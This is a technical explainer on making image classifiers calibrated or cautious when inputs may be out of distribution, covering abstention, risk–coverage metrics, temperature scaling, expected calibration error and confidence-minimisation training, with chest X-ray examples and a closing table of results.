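# Cautious and Calibrated Classifiers When Inputs May Be In or Out of Distribution

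## The setting: familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and two kinds of classifier

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "normal" or "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray, or one of ten digits for a handwritten character. Developers train it on labelled examples and test it on others from the same source, but once it is in use, inputs can also come from elsewhere. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), all others are out-of-distribution (OOD), and usually nothing marks which kind an input is. Researchers working on calibration try to make a classifier's confidence match how often it is right, which developers can check on familiar data. Those working on caution try to make it hold back when an input may be unfamiliar.

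### One hospital's classifier

Suppose hospital A trains a classifier on its own chest X-rays to tell normal lungs from pneumonia. The source of those X-rays, with its particular machines, patients and rate of pneumonia, is the training distribution, written p_ID. A year later the classifier also receives scans from hospital B, which has different machines and older patients. Occasionally it receives a scan whose only finding is a lung nodule, for which it has no label.

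For each scan the classifier computes one raw score per label, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If f_j is the score for label j, the probability of label j is

s_j = exp(f_j) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

Softmax converts scores of 2.2 for pneumonia and 0 for normal into probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. The larger one, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is commonly used as the confidence in the answer. Since the probabilities always sum to one, the nodule scan's probability is also split entirely between "normal" and "pneumonia". *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a zip-code reader shown a page with a bug splattered across it. Its softmax output has no option for "none of the above". Developers can't easily add that label, because they rarely have training examples of everything it would cover.

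The scans that reach the classifier in use follow a mixture of two distributions:

p_test = (1 − π)·p_ID + π·p_OOD

Here p_OOD is the distribution of inputs that do not come from hospital A's usual source, and π is the OOD share, the fraction of test inputs that are OOD. The formula describes tossing a coin for each new scan, with probability π of landing on "OOD", and then drawing the scan from the matching source. The classifier receives the scan but not the result of the toss. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, set up their problem this way, and Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, add that nobody knows π in advance.

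Not knowing π matters a good deal because the classifier's overall error rate depends on it. Suppose the classifier errs on 10% of ID scans and 60% of OOD scans (both figures are invented). Its overall error rate is (1 − π) × 0.10 + π × 0.60, which is 11% if π is 0.02, 20% if π is 0.2 and 35% if π is 0.5. The classifier and its score on hospital A's test set are the same in all three cases.

### Two kinds of unfamiliar input

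The nodule scan is a new-class input because its true label is not on the classifier's list. A pneumonia scan from hospital B is a shifted known-class input. It looks different, but "pneumonia" is still the right answer and the classifier may well give it. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, make the same distinction between new-class shifts and "covariate" shifts, which preserve the label. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group among the covariates.

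A classifier abstains when it gives no label and passes the input to a person or a fallback. Abstaining on a new-class input is always right, provided that a referral is better than a wrong answer, because every label the classifier could give is wrong. On a shifted known-class input, the right choice depends on how accurate the classifier remains. If it is right on 80 of every 100 scans from hospital B, abstaining on all 100 prevents 20 errors but loses 80 correct answers. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) argue in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* that abstaining on everything an outlier detector flags is too conservative, since models often get a fair share of OOD inputs right.

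In medicine, how much skill carries over varies widely. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran something close to the hospital A experiment with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without. A model trained on scans from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.750 on new NIH scans, 0.695 at Mount Sinai Hospital and 0.725 in Indiana. The drop at Mount Sinai was statistically significant and the drop in Indiana was not, but the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so a modest loss would have been hard to detect.

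*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that most AUROCs at outside sites were 0.90 or higher, although specificity (the share of healthy patients that a model correctly clears) and calibration often suffered. The predictions of such a classifier are still useful at a second hospital. In contrast, *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* reports that an eye-scan grader caught 92.7% of the patients who needed referral in one public dataset but 35.0% when its developers moved it to another. All the labels were still valid in the second dataset, but abstaining would have been right much of the time.

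The boundary between the two kinds is not always clear. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) built a test around a classifier that distinguishes healthy brains from brains with Alzheimer's disease on one type of MRI scan. MRI scans from a scanner model held out of training are shifted known-class inputs, and scans with strokes or tumours are new-class inputs. The test also includes CT scans of the same group of patients. Their labels remain correct in principle, but CT shows the shrinkage of brain tissue less clearly, so Gutbrod and colleagues expected unreliable answers and grouped the CT scans with the strokes and tumours. They call this group near-OOD, meaning inputs that still closely resemble the training data. Scans of the heart and abdomen, which do not, are far-OOD.

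A detector can catch other unfamiliar inputs yet miss many new-class ones, where abstaining is always right. *CLASP* (Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues, 2026) found this in chest X-rays. It took normal and pneumonia scans as ID and tested a detector on two kinds of OOD scan. With the better of two underlying models, the detector separated children's X-rays from the ID scans with an AUROC of about 99.9% (guessing gives 50%), but managed only about 65% on scans with findings outside the two known classes. A change of patient or machine leaves traces all over an image, while a new disease may alter one small patch. Such traces are strong enough that a network Zech and colleagues had earlier trained to identify the hospital system was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai scans.

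### Calibration and caution

A classifier is calibrated if, among all the inputs to which it gives confidence p, it is right on a fraction p of them:

P(the answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p

In Rudner and Toner's example of calibration, eight out of ten retina scans with an 80% predicted probability of disease do show disease. The probability in the formula is taken over a distribution, by default p_ID, because developers have labelled data from it. A classifier that is calibrated on p_ID may not be calibrated on other distributions. Zech and colleagues compared predicted with observed rates of pneumonia across hospitals, where a perfect match has a slope of 1. They found slopes from 0.047, for the Mount Sinai model on NIH scans, to 10.4, for the NIH model on Mount Sinai scans. Part of the reason is that pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the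 NIH scans, a difference that would make the predicted probabilities less accurate even if the images had looked alike.

A cautious classifier is designed to abstain, understate its confidence or return several labels when an input may be unfamiliar. Choi and colleagues, who use the word "conservative", train a classifier towards low confidence on a chosen set of uncertain examples. They prove that in the ideal case its top probability never exceeds the true one on the data used in training. Its confidence is therefore a lower bound, which they argue is an easier target than calibration and suits a system that abstains. But if the true chance of pneumonia for an ordinary scan is 0.9 and the classifier gives 0.7, a doctor who reads that figure as a probability will be misled.

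Calibrated classifiers can also abstain. Hospital A may decide to send every scan with an MSP below 0.8 to a radiologist. On the hospital's own scans, the remaining answers are right at least 80% of the time. But the classifier would still answer on a nodule scan with an MSP of 0.95. A calibrated classifier abstains based on a confidence that developers learned and checked on ID data, whereas a cautious classifier adds some protection against unfamiliar inputs, such as an outlier score (a number that estimates how unlike the training data an input is) or training that lowers confidence on unusual examples.

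### The size of a confidence and its rank

Calibration requires confidence to match accuracy, whereas abstaining below a threshold only requires wrong answers to rank below right ones. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, show the difference with two simulated models that give identical answers. For each input, they drew a chance q of being right, uniformly between 0 and 1. Model 1's confidence is q, and Model 2's is 0.9 + 0.1q, which never drops below 90% even where the model is nearly always wrong. Calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.02 for Model 1 and 0.45 for Model 2, but both had an AUROC of 0.82 for telling right answers from wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.8 for Model 1 and 0.98 for Model 2, the models abstain on exactly the same inputs.

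Conversely, a classifier that is right 90% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which inputs to refuse. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that calibration and ranking are independent requirements. They note that a developer can use a validation set to choose a threshold, such as one that refuses the 20% of inputs with the lowest confidence, without calibrated scores. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that many popular methods for calibration and for OOD detection made it harder to separate right predictions from wrong ones.

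This independence has a limit that matters for mixed streams. Model 2's inflated confidence doesn't disturb the order of its inputs, because the same rule inflates every one. Kamath and colleagues note that if a model is overconfident on some inputs and not on others, the order breaks as well. Suppose a model's confidence is around 0.85 on hospital A's scans, which matches its accuracy there, but 0.95 on nodule scans, where every answer is wrong. Any threshold high enough to refuse the nodule scans also refuses hospital A's scans, most of which the model answers correctly. Temperature scaling, a standard fix that divides all the raw scores by one constant, can't help here because with two labels it doesn't change the order of the confidences.

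A classifier's actual probabilities matter when somebody acts on them directly. Rudner and Toner mention a doctor who would treat a 0.1% chance of disease differently from a 30% chance, though neither scan would count as "likely diseased". The probabilities also matter when somebody sets the threshold by weighing the harm of errors against the burden of referrals, rather than by picking it on labelled data.

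### Measuring a classifier that may abstain

This example uses 1,000 scans with π = 0.2: 800 from hospital A, 100 from hospital B and 100 with nodules. The figures below are invented, but on hospital A's scans they are consistent with a calibrated classifier. Each middle cell shows the number of scans answered, with the number wrong in brackets.

| Answer if MSP is at least | Hospital A | Hospital B | Nodules | Coverage | Selective risk |
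|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no threshold | 800 (80) | 100 (20) | 100 (100) | 100% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 700 (35) | 70 (7) | 30 (30) | 80% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 500 (10) | 40 (2) | 10 (10) | 55% | 4% |

Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers. At the 0.80 threshold it answers 800 of 1,000 scans, so coverage is 80%. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered inputs. Of those 800 answers, 72 are wrong, so selective risk is 9%. The nodules are a tenth of the stream but account for 30 of the 72 errors at this threshold.

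Papers define coverage and selective risk differently. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, measure coverage over ID inputs only and treat every answered OOD input as an error. By their rules, the same row has a coverage of 700/800, or 87.5%, and a selective risk of 135/800, or about 17%. The risk differs only because the 63 correct answers on hospital B's scans now count as errors. Treating every answered OOD input as an error is harsh unless all the OOD inputs are new-class, in which case it makes no difference.

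The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. The table gives three points on the curve, and a hospital willing to accept 9% errors can see that the classifier will handle 80% of the scans. Some papers report the area under the curve, where lower is better, to compare methods without choosing a threshold.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting half. If a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one in 82 of 100 random pairs, the AUROC is 0.82. The two groups may be right and wrong answers, as in the simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues, or ID and OOD inputs, as in the detector test by Islam and colleagues. A score can separate ID from OOD inputs very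 well and still be bad at separating right from wrong answers. For example, a detector could identify every scan from hospital B without showing which of those scans the classifier got right.

The false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR at 95%) uses a single threshold. If ID inputs are the positives, the threshold is set so that 95% of them pass, and the rate is the share of OOD inputs that also pass. If 760 of hospital A's 800 scans pass and 60 of the 100 nodule scans also pass, the rate is 60%. Some papers swap the roles. Islam and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their rate is the share of ID scans that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD scans. For unseen chest findings that share was 85 to 88%, so a hospital that used the detector this way would send most of its ID scans to a radiologist.

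## How calibration works and why it can fail on unfamiliar inputs

Training alone rarely gives a neural network confidences that match its accuracy. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* that a network large enough to memorise its training examples can keep reducing its training loss by enlarging its weights. Larger weights spread the raw scores further apart and push the top probability towards 1, even when the answers stay the same. This usually makes the network overconfident, which developers can correct after training. The best-known correction is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found to be the simplest and fastest of several methods and often the most effective.

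### Temperature scaling

Hospital A starts by setting aside some labelled scans that the network did not train on, called the calibration set. The network computes its raw scores for each one. The developers then look for a single positive number T, the temperature, and divide every raw score by it before applying softmax:

s_j = exp(f_j / T) / Σ_k exp(f_k / T)

A temperature T above 1 pulls the probabilities together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. Developers usually pick the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the calibration set, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) describe in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. Cross-entropy is the average of −log(s), where s is the probability the classifier gave to the right label, so a confident mistake raises it a lot. The classifier then uses the same T for every input.

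Suppose the classifier has a third label, "collapsed lung", and for every calibration scan it gives the three labels the scores 4, 2 and 1 in some order. Real scores vary from scan to scan, but using the same three keeps the arithmetic short. Out of 100 scans, the label with score 4 is right for 63, the label with score 2 for 23, and the label with score 1 for 14.

| Temperature | Probability at score 4 | At score 2 | At score 1 | Cross-entropy |
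|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

Before scaling, the classifier assigns 84% confidence to answers that are right 63% of the time. At a temperature of T = 2, the probabilities match the observed frequencies, and cross-entropy is lower than at the other two temperatures. On real data, no single temperature fits every scan this well, so the chosen T is a compromise.

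Dividing all the scores by the same positive temperature T doesn't change their order, so the classifier's answers and accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro warn that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set, perhaps because the set is small, cross-entropy keeps falling as T approaches zero and every confidence approaches 100%. They suggest preventing this by forbidding temperatures below 1, but that would also stop the method from correcting underconfident networks, and some recent networks are underconfident.

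### Expected calibration error

To measure how far a classifier is from calibration, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ_j (|B_j| / n) × |acc(B_j) − conf(B_j)|

B_j is the set of answers in bin j, and n is the total number of answers. The invented figures below are for a classifier with a temperature fitted at hospital A, tested on 1,000 scans from each hospital.

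| Average confidence in the bin | Hospital A: answers | Hospital A: accuracy | Hospital B: answers | Hospital B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 60% | 300 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 78% | 300 | 65% |
| 0.96 | 500 | 95% | 400 | 80% |

For hospital A, the ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.011. For hospital B, it is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.139. The classifier's average confidence drops only slightly, from 84% at hospital A to 80% at hospital B, while its accuracy drops from 83% to 67%.

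ECE depends on how researchers draw the bins and is unreliable on small test sets, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. Some of the papers below use ten bins and others fifteen, and some use bins of equal width while others put equal numbers of answers in each, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If half the answers in a bin are always right and the other half are right 80% of the time, a confidence of 0.90 for every answer looks perfectly calibrated, although it is too low for the first half and too high for the second.

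### What the fit guarantees

Mattei and Loureiro show that at the best temperature T, the average cross-entropy on the calibration set equals the average expected under the classifier's own probabilities. Kumar and colleagues used a variant that picks T so that average confidence equals accuracy. In both cases the developers adjust one number and can make one average agree. Other methods fit a curve from confidence to accuracy, which can make confidence match accuracy in many bins at once, but the match is still an average over hospital A's scans.

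Training and temperature fitting do not constrain a network's confidence on inputs that hospital A never produces. Two networks that give identical probabilities on every scan from hospital A have the same training loss and get the same temperature. But on a nodule scan, one might have a confidence of 0.55 and the other 0.99, and no amount of data from hospital A would favour the first. Li and Hoiem, in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, offer this as a simple explanation of why networks make extremely confident errors on unfamiliar images.

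A classifier's accuracy on inputs from a new class is zero, so its calibration error on them equals its average confidence. With K labels, that confidence is at least 1/K, because it is the highest of K probabilities that sum to 1. A two-label classifier therefore has a calibration error of at least 0.5 on nodule scans at any temperature, unless developers add an "unknown" label.

### ReLU networks far from the training data

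The structure of a network determines its confidence where the data do not. ReLU networks, a very common kind, are built from units that output max(0, t), which means they pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that for almost every input x, the network's confidence in some label approaches 100% as x is multiplied by a larger and larger number α.

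The proof is short. Each unit is either on (t is positive) or off, and as long as no unit switches, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The units therefore divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one such function in each. A straight line out from the origin can't leave a region and come back, because the regions are convex, so it crosses only finitely many of them and ends up in one that goes on forever. In that last region, the score for label k is

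f_k(αx) = α·m_k + a_k

where m_k and a_k do not depend on α. If one label has the largest slope m_k, its lead over the others grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns a growing lead into a probability approaching 1. With slopes of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and no constants, the top probability is 0.67 at α = 10 and 0.99 at α = 50.

The theorem requires a piecewise linear network, which allows the usual convolutional, residual and pooling layers. It also requires that no two labels have identical weights in a region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition, since a normally trained network would hardly ever break it. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the scores by T only divides the slopes by T. With T = 2, the network in the example reaches 0.99 at α = 100 instead of 50. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each score is a sum of terms that shrink with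 distance from the training examples. Far away, all the scores approach zero, so each probability approaches 1/K.

The more serious limitation is that the theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore took random noise images and scaled them up until the network was 99.9% confident. For a network that sorts the small photos in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the median scaling factor was 8.1. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them.

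A deployed classifier is more likely to receive ordinary images from other sources, and on these the same network's confidence was less extreme. It averaged 0.95 on the network's own test photos and 0.80 on photos of house numbers. The network has no correct label for house numbers, so every prediction was wrong and the calibration error was also 0.80. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 0.99 on digits, 0.82 on handwritten letters and 0.65 on pictures of clothing. The theorem explains why nothing in the architecture forces confidence down, but in practice most problems come from inputs much closer to the training data than those the theorem covers.

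### Calibration under shift in earlier networks

When inputs have shifted but still belong to known classes, a classifier gets some answers right, so calibrated confidence is at least possible. *Can you trust your model's uncertainty?*, an influential 2019 comparison by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, reported that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate under shift, according to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). According to *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), the 2019 comparison also reported that temperature scaling worked on in-distribution data but often failed under even moderate shift.

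Those shifts included artificial distortions. In 2020, Li and Hoiem tested more natural shifts by dividing image collections into a familiar part, used for training and calibration, and an unfamiliar part. A gender classifier trained on faces aged 18 to 59 was tested on children and older people, a cat-or-dog classifier on new breeds, and an animal classifier on new species of mammals, birds, fish and herptiles (reptiles and amphibians). The unfamiliar images still belonged to classes the classifiers had been trained to recognize. The table gives the ECE before and after temperature scaling on familiar data, and for an average of ten networks with temperature scaling.

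| Task | Test images | One network | With temperature scaling | Ten networks with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | familiar | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Gender | unfamiliar | 0.109 | 0.087 | 0.077 |
| Cat or dog | familiar | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Cat or dog | unfamiliar | 0.078 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| Animal group | familiar | 0.048 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| Animal group | unfamiliar | 0.187 | 0.118 | 0.080 |

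Temperature scaling helped on the unfamiliar images in all three tasks, but it removed only about a fifth to a third of the error on them, compared with most of the error on familiar images. Li and Hoiem found that the fitted temperatures were too low for the unfamiliar images, and that raising them would have helped there without doing much harm on familiar ones.

They also tried letting the temperature rise with an outlier score, so that more unusual images would get lower confidence. When they fitted this rule on familiar images, the weight on the outlier score was usually zero, possibly because those images contained too little novelty to learn from. The score did prove useful when they "cheated" by including unfamiliar faces in the fit. The rule then reached a cross-entropy of 0.297, against 0.328 for ordinary temperature scaling fitted on the same faces.

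### Newer and pretrained networks

Some networks from the last few years, however, start out underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image classifiers with three older ones on ImageNet, a collection of photos in a thousand classes, and on 97 shifted versions of it. Ninety-five of these versions were made by applying 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog or blur, each at five levels of severity. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, classified 86.2% of ordinary ImageNet photos correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, mostly because its confidence was too low. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.016.

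The newer networks were underconfident at first. As the corruption got worse, their accuracy fell faster than their confidence, which narrowed the gap between them and lowered the ECE of the unscaled networks. Temperature scaling on clean photos removes this safety margin, because correcting underconfidence takes a temperature below 1, which raises confidence on every photo, including corrupted ones. For EVA, another of the newer networks, scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of severity and by 0.034 at the fifth.

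Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) got a similar result in *TrustMix*, where they used temperature scaling as a baseline for their own method. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, scaling reduced the ECE from 0.058 to 0.034 on clean photos but raised it from 0.028 to 0.101 on the most corrupted ones. For an older type of network on CIFAR-100, it reduced the ECE from 0.063 to 0.041 on clean photos and apparently from 0.288 to 0.225 on corrupted ones. With only three runs, however, the second improvement is within the margin of error. Whether ID calibration helps or hurts under shift seems to depend a good deal on whether the network was overconfident or underconfident to begin with.

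A hospital is more likely to face a new scanner or a different mix of patients than a synthetic corruption. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts of this kind, including tasks on chest X-rays, mammograms and eye scans. Models that started from a foundation model (a large network already trained on a broad collection of images) were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, both on ID data and under shift. A separate comparison of model sizes indicated that the gain came from the earlier training and not from the larger networks.

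This advantage may depend on how closely the earlier training resembles the new task. When Hekler and colleagues retrained their networks on photos of skin lesions and then corrupted the photos, calibration error again rose along with classification error in every network, including ConvNeXt. They suggest that the robustness on ImageNet came largely from training on vast amounts of similar images.

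Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite images, leaving the networks unchanged and training a small classifier on top of each for four tasks. On clean images the ECE averaged under 0.04. With the heaviest simulated cloud it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, and average accuracy fell from 84% to 15%. Clouds at that level cover the whole image and remove much of the information needed for a right answer, but a calibrated classifier would have had very low confidence. The networks stayed confident enough that abstaining on low confidence could not avoid the errors. Motion blur had a much milder effect, and at the middle level of severity 13 of the 16 networks had an ECE below 0.2.

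Calibration on clean images also barely predicted which networks would be best calibrated under medium cloud. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the networks by ECE in each condition and found a Kendall's τ of 0.07 between the two rankings, where 1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones. Neither temperature scaling on 400 clean images nor averaging five classifiers made up for the loss of calibration. A third method, a Gaussian process, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

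### Where ID calibration carries over

Calibration remains good under some shifts. In Li and Hoiem's fourth task, recognising objects in photos, the familiar and unfamiliar images came from the same photo-sharing site, but different teams had collected them at different times. Without temperature scaling, the ECE was 0.005 on the familiar photos and 0.010 on the unfamiliar ones. Although scaling could worsen the calibration of Hekler and colleagues' newer networks, they still had a lower ECE afterwards than the older networks, even under severe shift.

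Calibrating on ID data can also be worthwhile when the confidences it produces are wrong elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues combined two networks for each task. One was a standard network, and the other was a "robust" network whose developers had tried to stop it from relying on cues that might not hold elsewhere. They calibrated each on ID data and averaged the probabilities. These are the average accuracies over 11 natural shifts, such as new countries in satellite data or new species of animal:

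| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust network | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated average | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The combination was more accurate than either network on both ID and OOD inputs, although it was built without any OOD data. Calibration helped. Across a larger group of 14 datasets, OOD accuracy was 74.7% with calibration and 73.1% when the networks were averaged without it. Yet both networks were poorly calibrated on OOD inputs. The standard network had an ECE of 0.113 on OOD inputs and 0.016 on ID inputs, while the robust network had 0.068 and 0.023.

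Averaging the two networks' probabilities can produce good answers even when their confidences are wrong, because the more reliable network only needs to outweigh the other often enough. For example, if the standard network relies on a bear's shaggy mane and the new bears have none, its probabilities for that image may be nearly even, so the robust network decides the answer. Calibration keeps an overconfident network from dominating the average. The method works less well when a misleading cue reverses between training and test. In one of the three datasets built this way, most waterbirds in the training images appeared against water, while the test images showed them on land. The standard network then assigns high probability to the wrong answer, and the accuracy of the average fell between those of the two networks.

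Averaging can improve the confidences themselves, as it did for Li and Hoiem. Roschewitz and colleagues found that averages of three models were better calibrated under shift than single models, and that calibrating each model before averaging worked best. The five classifiers that Lehmann and colleagues averaged were all built on the same unchanged network, so they had few ways to differ, which may be why they gained so little.

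### Calibrating on the wrong distribution

These failures arguably don't count against calibration itself, because the developers calibrated on one distribution and tested on another. They should calibrate on the distribution they expect to face, and there is good evidence that this helps. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) presents a method of calibrating for a shifted distribution and tests it on, among others, classifiers trained on ImageNet photos and applied to sketches of the same objects. These classifiers had an ECE above 0.55 without calibration, and the method often reduced it to below 0.15. An ECE of 0.15 is still about ten times what temperature scaling achieved for ConvNeXt on ordinary photos.

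Calibrating on even a rough stand-in for unfamiliar data can help. Roschewitz and colleagues enlarged the calibration set by about a tenth with photos of textures unrelated to any of the tasks. For single models, this gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks. With the photos added, ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shift. But the photos often worsened calibration on in-distribution data, probably because they raise the temperature, which lowers confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images alike. When the researchers averaged several models, adding the photos often worsened calibration even under shift, perhaps because averaging had already lowered the confidences.

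For a mixed stream, however, the right distribution to calibrate on depends on the unknown OOD share π. In the two-hospital table, answers with a confidence of 0.96 were right 95% of the time at hospital A and 80% of the time at hospital B. If a fifth of the scans come from hospital B, 92.5% of these answers are right overall. If half do, about 88% are right. A developer who knew π could replace 0.96 with the overall accuracy and be perfectly calibrated over the stream, but the new confidence would be too low for scans from hospital A and much too high for those from hospital B.

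Adjusting the confidence alone cannot separate the two groups, because their scans have the same confidence. The network may well contain other information that would separate them. Shin and Kim (2026) calculate in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that, in a vision transformer that describes each image with 768 numbers, a small change to those numbers affects the MSP only if it has a component along one particular direction. Small changes along the other 767 directions can indicate that a scan is unusual without changing the confidence.

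## How classifiers are made cautious: training for low confidence, and answering with several labels

Besides adjusting a classifier's confidences after training, developers can make it more cautious on unfamiliar inputs by training the network to give low confidence on examples where high confidence would be unjustified. They can also let the classifier answer with several labels, such as "normal or pneumonia", when there is too little evidence to choose between them.

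### Training for low confidence

Outlier Exposure, which Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich proposed in 2018, continues the training of a finished classifier on two sets of data. One is the ordinary labelled training set. The other is a huge collection of unrelated images, chosen so that it doesn't overlap with the training data, and on these the training pushes the network to spread its probability evenly over all the labels. Data-Driven Confidence Minimization (DCM), the method of Choi and colleagues, keeps the objective but changes the second set, which they call the uncertainty set. Both methods minimise

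L = average over known data of [−log s_y] + λ × average over the uncertainty set of [−(1/K) Σ_j log s_j]

Here s_y is the probability of the right label and K is the number of labels. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second term, weighted by λ, is smallest when every label has probability 1/K. Choi and colleagues use λ = 0.5 in nearly all their tests.

In the version of DCM for detecting OOD inputs, the uncertainty set is a sample of unlabelled inputs from the stream the classifier will face. It contains both ID and OOD inputs, and nobody has to sort them. The second term trains the classifier to have low confidence on both kinds, but the first term counteracts this only on ID inputs.

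To see where the two pulls balance, take an input that appears in both sets, with true label probabilities p, and write u for the even distribution. The slope of the first term with respect to the raw scores is s − p, and the slope of the second is s − u. At the optimum the weighted sum is zero:

(s − p) + λ(s − u) = 0, so s = (p + λu) / (1 + λ)

With ten labels and λ = 0.5, a known input whose label is certain gets (1 + 0.05) / 1.5 = 0.70 for the right label and about 0.03 for each of the other nine. An unknown input gets 0.10 for every label. Any threshold between 0.10 and 0.70 therefore separates known from unknown inputs perfectly. But this training also makes the classifier underconfident on known inputs. It is always right on them with a confidence of only 0.70, so its calibration error there is 0.30.

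Training lowers confidence on ID inputs slightly less if they make up only part of the uncertainty set. In most of Choi and colleagues' OOD tests, they made up five sixths of it, which weakens the training pressure toward low confidence on ID inputs and raises their ideal confidence to 0.74. In Outlier Exposure, the set used to train for low confidence contains no ID inputs, so their ideal confidence stays at 1.

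In the ideal case, a developer could also recover the original probabilities. The formula moves every probability the same fraction of the way towards 1/K, and p = (1 + λ)s − λu reverses it. The reversal turns 0.70 back into 1 but leaves 0.10 at 0.10, because the formula doesn't change an even distribution. A real network won't reach the exact optimum, so the developer would have to fit the correction on held-out ID data. Still, low confidence on unknown inputs is compatible with calibration on known ones, as long as the two kinds differ enough for the network to treat them differently.

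### What Choi and colleagues prove

Their Proposition 4.1, the lower bound on confidence mentioned earlier, holds for a flexible enough network at the optimum, on inputs in the training or uncertainty set. Satisfying the bound doesn't by itself make a classifier good at abstaining, since a network that assigns every label probability 1/K on every input also satisfies it.

Proposition 4.2 is more useful. It states that if the training loss comes close enough to its minimum, every known input gets a higher MSP than every unknown one. The loss above that minimum is an average distance between the network's probabilities and the ideal ones, so if it is tiny, no single example can be far from its ideal. The MSP therefore stays near 0.70 for known examples and near 0.10 for unknown ones. Choi and colleagues also assume that the network's probabilities change gradually with the input, which extends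 the result to new inputs close to those examples.

They also assume that known and unknown inputs are never close to each other and that every input has one certain label. The second assumption matters for hard but familiar inputs. If an ID image could equally well belong to two of the ten classes, its ideal confidence is (0.5 + 0.05) / 1.5, or 0.37. If it could equally well belong to any of the ten, its ideal confidence is 0.10, the same as for an unknown input.

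The proof also requires the loss to be very close to its minimum. For ten labels and λ = 0.5, the average loss must be within roughly 0.18/N of the minimum, where N is the number of examples. With 6,000 images, that is 0.00003. Networks may separate the two kinds well before they get that close, but only experiments can show whether they do.

### Learning caution from mistakes on familiar data

One version of DCM uses no OOD data. Choi and colleagues ran a trained network on held-out labelled ID images, put the misclassified images into the uncertainty set and added the correctly classified ones to the training set. They tested this version on four tasks where the inputs came from known classes but had shifted: corrupted CIFAR-10 photos, the waterbirds and landbirds on misleading backgrounds, tissue slides to be checked for tumours from hospitals outside the training data, and satellite images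 from later years.

The fairest comparison is with a network that was simply trained further on the same held-out images, since both used the same extra labels. The table gives the ECE of both.

| Task | ID: further training | ID: DCM | Shifted: further training | Shifted: DCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.127 | 0.123 |
| Birds | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.153 | 0.139 |
| Tumour tissue | 0.028 | 0.099 | 0.236 | 0.115 |
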